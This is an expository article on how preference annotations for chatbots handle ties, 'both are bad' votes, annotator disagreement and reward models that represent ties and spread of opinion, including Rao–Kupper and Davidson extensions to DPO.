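Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every one of them, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The change in ties is well within the margin of error, so the growth in "both are bad" was matched by a fall in the share of votes for a winner.

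In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that had a winner, with no upward or downward trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share fell in the first months after May 2023, but the data from that year are thin because 92% of the votes date from 2024.

Harder questions don't seem to explain this pattern. The log contains no text, but it records each prompt's language and length and several ratings of its difficulty. Adjusting for language and difficulty barely changed the result, and even on easy English prompts the rise was 1.30 points a month. Chen and colleagues also checked for changes to the website and to how companies ran the models. The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis.

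The pool of voters could have changed too, so they followed individual voters, identified in the log by a code derived from their network address. Among the 24,508 codes whose votes spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, although this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and is less precise. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards, as their first vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they joined.

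A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, going from 19.4% to 20.6%. The most likely explanation is that people got used to better chatbots. The data can't show whether voters raised their standards or learned to notice more flaws. Several people may also share a network address.

This drift is a reason not to merge "both are bad" with ties. Suppose 100 people vote on two models. Forty choose A, 20 choose B, 20 report a tie and 20 say both are bad. If each vote in the last two groups counts as half a win for each model, A scores 60%. Later, 30 choose A, 15 choose B, 20 report a tie and 35 say both are bad. A's score falls to 57.5%, so A seems to have lost ground to B, although the people who choose between them still favour A by two to one.

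Chen and colleagues propose a correction for the "both are bad" share. For each of 18 models with many votes, they measured the monthly drift on pairs without that model and subtracted it from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could therefore keep a few unchanged models in every round of annotation to measure how much standards have changed. Whether to remove the drift depends on the purpose. If users now need better answers, the label should reflect their current standards, so the team recommends reporting both the raw and the corrected figures.

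They also suggest collecting both a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability for every comparison. Response sets, in which annotators mark every option they find reasonable, also record acceptability. Meta had already done something similar with its Llama 2 safety data, in which both responses were safe in 47% of comparisons, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. A forced choice alone would have recorded one winner and one loser in all three cases.

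### What causes a draw

Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that two players are equally strong. In the Elo system, the update after each battle is

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where K sets the size of the change and the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A model with an expected result of 0.75 loses a quarter of K when it draws, and its weaker opponent gains the same amount.

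Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether this makes sense for chatbots. They used three sets of Arena battles, about 160,000 in all, of which 30–40% were draws. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In a second run, they skipped the update after every draw but still included draws among the results to predict.

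Skipping those updates improved prediction accuracy by about 1–3% in relative terms. For Elo ratings of chatbots that search the web, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. This small gain came from ignoring about a third of the data. When Tang and colleagues ignored the same number of battles at random, accuracy stayed about the same.

The difference between two chatbots' ratings hardly predicted whether they would draw. Only the most unequal tenth of pairings drew less often than the rest, by 4–11%. The prompt mattered more. An AI model rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. For example, a strong and a weak chatbot will both say Paris when asked for the capital of France.

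These draws probably include "both are bad" votes, since Tang and colleagues worked with only wins, losses and draws. In the log that Chen and colleagues used, ties were 18.7% of the votes and "both are bad" 17.0%, which together fall within the 30–40% range. If the draws do include these votes, the study mixes easy questions that both models answered well with hard ones that both got wrong. That might be why draws were no more common on difficult prompts than on average ones. It might also help reconcile the result with *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which found ties most common between models of similar quality.

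A tie can still be a good label for training a reward model. If two chatbots both answer "Paris", their responses are equally good, and the reward model should score them equally. This doesn't mean the chatbots are equally good in general.

### Indifferent and torn annotators

A tie button also gives the same label to indifference and inner conflict, two states that Flanigan and Si distinguish. Social psychologists faced the same problem with attitude scales that run from "dislike" to "like", because people who don't care about something and people with strongly mixed feelings both choose the middle.

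In the early 1970s they began to measure liking and disliking separately. From the two ratings they calculated

total feeling = liking + disliking

polarization = the difference between liking and disliking

ambivalence = total feeling − polarization

Someone who rates both liking and disliking at 0 has no feelings about the matter and an ambivalence of 0. Someone who rates both at 4 has a total of 8, a polarization of 0 and an ambivalence of 8. Ambivalence defined this way is always twice the lower rating. Apart from the factor of two, this is the formula Fortemps and Słowiński use for "both", which takes the smaller of the evidence for and the evidence against.

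The formula doesn't account for how far the stronger feeling exceeds the weaker one. Someone who gives ratings of 3 and 3 gets the same ambivalence score as someone who gives 5 and 3, although the second person clearly leans one way. Another common index, three times the weaker rating minus the stronger, gives 6 for the first person and 4 for the second. Both indices would require a developer to ask two questions about each comparison, while a tie button requires one press.

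People may also choose the midpoint of a scale to avoid admitting that they have no opinion when they feel they ought to have one. Chatbot Arena has no "cannot judge" button, so a voter who can't follow either answer may press "tie" instead of leaving without voting.

### The case against a "don't know" button

A "don't know" button seems the obvious way to stop people from inventing opinions. The worry that they do so goes back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that on several political issues the earlier and later answers were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

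The best evidence against offering a "no opinion" option comes from *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002), which analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. The researchers considered two explanations for why people choose the option. They may have no opinion, or they may have one but prefer to avoid the mental work of forming and reporting an answer, which survey researchers call satisficing. The option appealed most to respondents with the least education. Offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, as it should have done if it had mainly removed random answers.

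The strongest case for forced choice in annotation is that people may press "can't tell" to avoid the effort of deciding. An annotator who is paid by the task and has two long responses to read may have even more reason to do this than someone answering a survey at home. The kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues also supports forced choice, because undecided people seemed to have leanings after all.

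But Krosnick and colleagues used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran an online experiment with 4,810 people in the United States. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and also offered "don't know" to a random half. Respondents who knew less about politics chose it more often, and people who had the option but gave an opinion anyway were more confident in their answers. One respondent who had answered "don't know" about the estate tax later faced the same question without that option, and told the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

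The option changed estimates of public opinion only on some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. It had the most effect among poorly informed people and on issues that get little public attention. On such issues it could also change the apparent gap between groups, because the less informed group contained more people who were guessing.

If annotation works similarly, a "can't tell" button helps little when people compare two birthday poems, and may tempt them to skip reading them. It helps more when a general pool of annotators compares medical or legal advice.

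### Answers without a preference behind them

A forced choice can reveal an annotator's preference only if the annotator has one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations do not reflect a preference, especially when annotators judge values or harm. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 pairs of very similar responses to very similar prompts, with both responses in each pair rated by the same person. In about a fifth of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

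In 44 of the inconsistent cases, both the prompt and the response were identical. One annotator scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference, and another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

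The 44 cases were all already inconsistent, so these numbers don't show that most annotations are non-attitudes. The researchers also used the content to tell the two categories apart, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistency about greetings and similar content counted as a non-attitude.

In their second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

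These errors did not cancel out, as random errors largely would. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The scale could explain part of this gap, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can hardly be inconsistent by 15 points. The consistent annotators are therefore not necessarily the better judges, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others would improve a reward model. Like Saravanan and colleagues, they suggest giving annotators a small share of items twice.

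A "no opinion" button would help with the greeting only if annotators realised that they had no real preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would. Fifty participants read pairs of AI responses, chose the better one in each pair and explained their choice on the next page. Four times for each participant, that page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

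After the swap, many participants defended the response they had rejected. One had chosen a response that correctly mentioned Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this choice blindness and had earlier found it by swapping photographs of faces.

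The experiment is better evidence that a written justification does not prove a settled preference than it is of how often labels are wrong. The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because nobody swaps the responses in ordinary annotation. Participants may have had a reason for their choice and forgotten the text a moment later, especially as they no longer saw the two responses side by side. Some of their explanations even fitted the response they had originally chosen. Wu also found that participants agreed with the existing labels for these comparisons only 56.1% of the time.

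The harm from forced guesses depends on which comparisons people guess on. Wu trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners did little harm, while reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps left the models with almost nothing learned. Guessing is less harmful than this, since about half the guesses would be right by chance. But people probably guess most often on close comparisons, where wrong labels do the most damage. This is a reason to ask for a grade along with a forced choice and leave comparisons with the lowest grade out of training, as Meta did for Llama 3.

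## Disagreement between annotators, and whether reward models register it

Leaving close comparisons out of training makes sense if annotators who disagree about them are mostly guessing. Dataset builders have traditionally made a similar assumption about all disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes their view that each item has one correct label and that differences between annotators are noise, which a developer removes by combining their answers. On this view, if four annotators call a comment threatening and a fifth calls it harmless, the fifth has made a mistake and the vote corrects it.

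In the 2010s, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty used a framework called CrowdTruth to argue that annotators often disagree because the item is ambiguous, so a developer who keeps only the winning label loses information about the item. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found support for this in natural-language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. The disagreement persisted as ratings accumulated, whereas random mistakes should have averaged out.

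Safety ratings also gave reason to doubt that disagreement is only random error. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that annotators disagreed substantially in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and that demographic factors predicted the disagreement, which random error would not explain.

Still, not every disagreement is informative, since annotators with no real preference also disagree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how much of each response annotators read. Reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement, which is evidence against inattention as the main cause. Even with these records, it is hard to tell differing opinions from low confidence and careless work.

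### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of ordinary chatbot requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, who could report a tie or call one response slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang's team treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. NVIDIA's published version leaves out items with high disagreement, so Zhang's team put them back.

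They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had reported ties or slight preferences. One slight preference for A and one for B did not count, but a significant preference for A and a slight one for B did. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. Some annotators significantly preferred A while others significantly preferred B in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

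The team then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example of a request | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift? | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
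| Taste | Write a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | How may I physically discipline a pet? | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | Solve a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | Design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | Answer a question built on a false claim about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
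| Errors in a response | Find a generator in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One answer about the necklace had 356 words and the other 53, and annotators could reasonably prefer either. Errors in the responses, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did, played a part in only 14% of the diverging pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. These figures exclude the annotators' own mistakes.

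The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the annotators. One response in a pair is usually longer, so a disagreement can be attributed to length even when an annotator guessed. The sorting was also partly subjective. When three members of the team labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The categories are better evidence that reasonable people could disagree about these pairs than that the annotators disagreed for the listed reasons.

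### Decisive scores for divisive pairs

Ideally, a reward model would score the better response much higher when annotators agree and only slightly higher, or no higher, when they are divided. To test whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model and a model that predicts each response's score from 1 to 5, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained each kind once on combined labels and once with every annotator's judgement as a separate record, then tested each resulting model on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

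These are the average gaps between the two responses in a pair for the score-predicting model trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels:

| Annotators' judgements | Average gap in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 1.57 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
| Diverging pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Agreed tie | 0.86 |

The gap was somewhat smaller for diverging pairs than for agreed ones. But it was larger when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses than for diverging pairs in general, the reverse of what a developer would want.

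Training on every judgement made the Bradley–Terry model less confident overall, so it did not solve the problem. In MultiPref, the average probability the model assigned to the response it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed preferences, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties.

The team also tried to use a small lead to predict when annotators would disagree. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen non-diverging pair. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, whether they were trained on majority labels or on all the votes.

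A likely reason is that a reward model learns which features win votes on average, such as thoroughness, and gives responses with those features just as large a lead when readers are divided about them. Even a small lead would be an ambiguous sign of disagreement, because an ideal model would also score two responses almost equally when annotators agree that they are tied.

### A mean and a variance

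To represent ties and conflict differently, the reward model needs a second number. Zhang and colleagues trained one that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The mean is the response's average quality in the eyes of annotators, and the standard deviation is how far their opinions spread around it. The difference between the rewards of A and B then follows a normal distribution with

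mean = μA − μB

variance = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

The correlation ρ accounts for an annotator's tendency to judge two similar responses alike. The team set it to the share of annotators who reported a tie, multiplied by a factor of 0, 0.5 or 1 that they chose on separate data. A higher correlation narrows the distribution. The team used ρ only in training, because nobody knows the share of ties for a new pair.

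Fixed intervals turn the difference d = r(A) − r(B) into a label:

- A tie if d is between −0.5 and 0.5
- A slight preference for A if d is at least 0.5 but below 1.5
- A significant preference for A if d is 1.5 or more

Preferences for B mirror these. The area under the curve in each interval is the predicted share of annotators who give that label. Training moves the predicted shares towards the actual ones by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

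Suppose that A and B have equal means. The predictions then depend on the standard deviation of the difference:

| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |

The first column resembles the *equal* version of the knee comparison, and the second resembles the *split* version. A Bradley–Terry model gives A an even chance of being preferred in both. The *can't-tell* version still cannot be represented, because no interval corresponds to an abstention.

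To detect divisive pairs, the team calculated |μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB), with λ tuned on 500 examples. A low value means that the spread of opinion is large compared with the difference between the means. They compared the model with an earlier mean-and-variance model by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences. They also trained a classifier that predicts what share of annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It classifies a pair as divisive if it predicts many 1s and 5s.

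| Reward model | Annotators' choices predicted, MultiPref | Same, HelpSteer2 | AUROC for divisive pairs, MultiPref | Same, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |
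| Five-score classifier | – | 65.9% | – | 0.648 |

The new model detected disagreement without becoming worse at predicting choices, but its scores are modest. An AUROC of 0.615 means it ranks a diverging pair above a non-diverging one about 62% of the time, so a developer could use it to choose batches to review again but not to judge individual pairs.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain mathematically why a model cannot learn the spread of rewards from choices between A and B alone. If the two rewards are independent, the chance that an annotator chooses A depends only on A's mean lead over B divided by the standard deviation of that lead. A lead of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 84%, and so does a lead of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Doubling every mean and standard deviation therefore leaves all the model's predictions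 unchanged.

Fixing the intervals for ties and slight preferences at 0.5 and 1.5 removes this freedom, so the first case predicts 24% ties and the second 12%. This is a strong argument for keeping the tie button and the grades, since they can show how widely opinions vary when the choices alone cannot.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding two yes-or-no labels to each response, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low bar and 16% put it above the high bar, its score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Unlike comparisons, these labels also fix the zero point of the scores.

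In one test with MultiPref, a model with such labels from an AI judge scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for an ordinary mean-and-variance model. On a second benchmark, the model with the judge's labels scored 58.2%, slightly below a plain Bradley–Terry model at 59.3%. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from the AI judge's knowledge of what a good response looks like rather than from a better estimate of the spread.

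A normal distribution has only one peak, so it describes two opposed groups of annotators badly. If half the annotators score a response 1 and the other half 5, the best-fitting normal curve peaks at 3, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a model that generates many possible scores for the same response, which can cluster around several peaks. In a comparison with repeated human annotations, the generated scores separated into more distinct peaks as disagreement grew. The five-score classifier can also represent two opposed groups, which may be why it detected disagreement best in HelpSteer2.

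### Refusals and clarifying questions

Like the ordinary reward models, an AI judge had trouble registering disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge the Arena-Hard benchmark's instructions, which allow ties, and found that it picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time, chose the refusal 18% of the time and called a tie 13% of the time.

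The judge's verdicts also varied with the style of refusal. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons with refusals that did not, while refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won only 22%.

Some developers train a model to follow a fixed policy when people are likely to disagree, such as refusing if anyone would consider the answer unsafe, or asking what the user meant. In a test of the second policy on prompts with missing information, an AI judge gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification and 8.48 to those that covered several interpretations.

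They then used the five-score classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. In six others, one of the models asked for clarification, and that model lost in five of them.

Naming a winner on a diverging pair can be reasonable. If three annotators prefer A and one prefers B, a judge that picks A agrees with most of them. But the judge picks in the same direction every time, so a model with a cautious policy loses points for the policy, however well it carries it out. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. A developer who does so should probably report those prompts separately, because they include many of the requests where a model's refusal policy matters most.

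### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Ordinary annotators might disagree because they lack expertise. To test whether specialists agree more, Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, the severity of potential harm and "boundaries" (how clearly the response explains the limits of an AI). They practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then worked alone.

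The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was −0.001 for severity of harm, −0.014 for likelihood of harm and −0.203 for boundaries.

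Such figures can exaggerate disagreement, because both measures also fall when the responses hardly differ. That may have happened on the two harm scales, where the ratings of one psychiatrist, Expert C, averaged above 4.7 on each. The disagreement about boundaries is harder to explain this way. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

In interviews, annotator C said they gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Annotator A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The 332 identical ratings support C's account, although the experiment with swapped responses showed that people sometimes defend choices they never made. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither annotator's standard.

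Differences in strictness between annotators matter less when they compare responses than when they label each one separately. An annotator who scores every response two points lower than a colleague still ranks the responses in the same order. With labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the same difference in strictness can reverse the verdict.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD. Extra practice might have brought their ratings closer together, although Jafari and colleagues suspect that it would have produced conformity. Because the study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, it can show that experts sometimes disagree in this way, but not how often. Each psychiatrist rated every response only once, so the study can't measure how consistent each one's ratings were.

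Annotators of hate speech also seem to have different thresholds. In the HateXplain dataset, they highlight the words that led them to a label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on which they were divided between "hateful" and "offensive". In 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They apparently noticed the same evidence but disagreed about how serious it was, though a short post with one slur leaves little else to highlight.

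### When to keep a split vote

Whether a developer should preserve such disagreement depends on the annotators' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have the authority to decide because they represent the public.

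Suppose that seven annotators prefer response A and three prefer B.

| Role of the annotators | What the 7–3 vote means | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | At least three misjudged what the designers want | Use the majority, or let the designers decide |
| Evidence about a fact | A is probably right, if annotators are reliable | Use the majority and check close votes |
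| Evidence about a community | Roughly 70% of people prefer A | Keep the share |
| Authority | A won the vote | Apply a fair decision rule, often the majority |

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of using annotators to extend the designers' judgement. In 2022 its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also preferred applicants who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Disagreement in such a project is a reason to clarify the instructions, and there is little point in training the reward model to reflect it. Coyne considers using annotators this way suitable for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since a company may decide how its product talks.

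When annotators judge a question of fact, the case for majority vote rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each annotator independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. The reasoning fails if annotators share a misconception. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time.

The vote count is useful even when the majority's choice is the best label. If the two answers were equally likely to be right beforehand and each annotator is 70% reliable, a 6–5 majority has a 30% chance of being wrong, but an 8–3 majority has only about a 1% chance. A developer who wants to know whether rest or exercise is better for a sore knee should therefore send a 6–5 vote to a specialist, rather than treat the share of votes for rest as the degree to which it is true that rest works.

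If the question is what a community finds offensive, the model needs to learn the spread of opinion. A majority label would treat 70% agreement the same as 100%, while training on the share of annotators who chose each label keeps the difference. Screening out annotators who disagree with the designers would remove opinions that the developer wanted to measure.

The hardest question is whether annotators have the authority to settle disputes that have no correct answer. Majority rule is a common way to settle them, and Coyne notes that it is easier to justify when the losers have other chances to win. A random group may have some claim to represent the public, but a pool of paid annotators recruited for convenience has a much weaker one. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) add that most people affected by a system never annotate anything,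 and argue that these people should also have a say in which labels to use and how to collect them.

Some practical results also favour majority labels. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices slightly better than the one trained on all votes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref to check whether the choice of annotators affects a ranking of models. Each comparison had two expert annotators and two ordinary ones, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items. When the annotators within each pair agreed, the two pairs still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six models.

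This stability depends on having few models, with win rates that are far apart. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two models with close win rates. Jha estimates a 28% probability that the switch would change the order somewhere in a ranking of six models, rising to 86% for ten models and nearly 100% for twenty.

Jha expects reward models to inherit the reversals, since they learn from individual comparisons, but did not test this. Random reversals might partly cancel out over a large training set, as they do in a ranking, but the errors from repeatedly outvoting the same minority would not. If three annotators who prefer short answers are outvoted 7–3 on every comparison about length, the majority labels won't reflect their preference at all. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) raises this objection on behalf of marginalised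 groups, whose experience of harmful content the majority may not share.

To find out whether the same annotators are repeatedly outvoted, a developer needs records that show who cast each vote. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) therefore recommends keeping every annotator's original labels under a persistent anonymous identifier, and marking missing answers separately from negative ones. HelpSteer2's standard release contains only combined scores, so Jha could not include it in the comparison of annotator groups.

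## Training on ties

A developer who keeps ties in the records still has to decide what a reward model should learn from them. The Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes, a win for A or a win for B. Even when two responses have the same score, it cannot predict that most annotators will call them equal.

Developers get around this by dropping ties, tossing a coin to pick the winner, or counting each tie as half a win for both sides. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) describes another common approach, counting a tie as a full win for both. If 40 annotators choose A, 30 choose B and 30 report a tie, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins.

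| Treatment of the 30 ties | Wins for A and B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 40 and 30 | 0.29 |
| Half a win each | 55 and 45 | 0.20 |
| A full win each | 70 and 60 | 0.15 |

A leads in every row, but its lead in the last row is about half its lead in the first. Deciding ties by coin toss gives the same result as counting each tie as half a win, but only on average.

### Two models with a third outcome

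P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967, and Roger Davidson did so in a different way in 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) expresses both extensions in terms of reward scores. If d is the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B), and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), then the Bradley–Terry probability of a win for A is σ(d).

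Rao and Kupper start from the limits of perception. An annotator senses the gap between two responses with some random error, and does not notice a difference smaller than a threshold α. The annotator names A if the sensed gap is above α, names B if it is below −α, and otherwise reports a tie:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The tie parameter is e^α. If the parameter is 3, α is about 1.10, and two responses with equal scores each win a quarter of the time and tie half the time. If the parameter is 1, the threshold α is zero and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry. The mean-and-variance model of Zhang and colleagues has a similar interval for ties, but unlike Rao and Kupper's model, it lets the spread of opinion vary from pair to pair.

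Davidson wanted to keep a property that this model loses. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A winning rather than B are e^d, which is 7.4 to 1 for a gap of 2. With a threshold of 1.10, they rise to 16 to 1. Davidson kept the original odds and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. With strengths a = e^r(A) and b = e^r(B), the three outcomes have these weights:

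A wins: a

B wins: b

Tie: 2ν√(ab)

Each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the total weight. If the tie parameter ν is 1 and the strengths are equal, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1 to 2, so half the comparisons are ties. For a gap of 2, if b is 1 and a is 7.39, the tie has a weight of 5.44 and the total is 13.83.

| Score gap | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
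| 0 | Bradley–Terry | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 0 | Rao–Kupper | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | Davidson | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Bradley–Terry | 0.88 | – | 0.12 |
| 2 | Rao–Kupper | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Davidson | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Bradley–Terry | 0.98 | – | 0.02 |
| 4 | Rao–Kupper | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Davidson | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

As the gap in quality between two responses grows, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly in Davidson's model. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives parameters of 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, but a developer can also estimate the parameters from data. If annotators called equally good responses a tie 80% of the time, the parameters would be 9 and 4.

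Davidson's model also gives some support to the half-win shortcut. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that fitting the model requires only the total number of ties and each option's wins plus half its ties. If every pair of options is compared equally often, the ranking is the same as in a league with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the tie parameter.

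When ν is 1, the probability of a win for A is σ(d/2)², and the probability of a tie is 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). These are the probabilities that would result if the annotator made two independent Bradley–Terry choices at half the gap and reported a tie whenever the two choices differed. Fitting this model is therefore the same as fitting Bradley–Terry with each tie counted as half a win for each response, except that the scores come out twice as far apart.

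### Tied pairs in DPO

In DPO, the score of a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley–Terry with each of the two tie models, Rao–Kupper and Davidson, and labelled every pair as a win or a tie. Training on a win widens the gap between the two responses' scores, and training on a tie pulls the gap towards zero. At a gap of 2, the pull from a tie is about three times as strong with Rao–Kupper as with Davidson.

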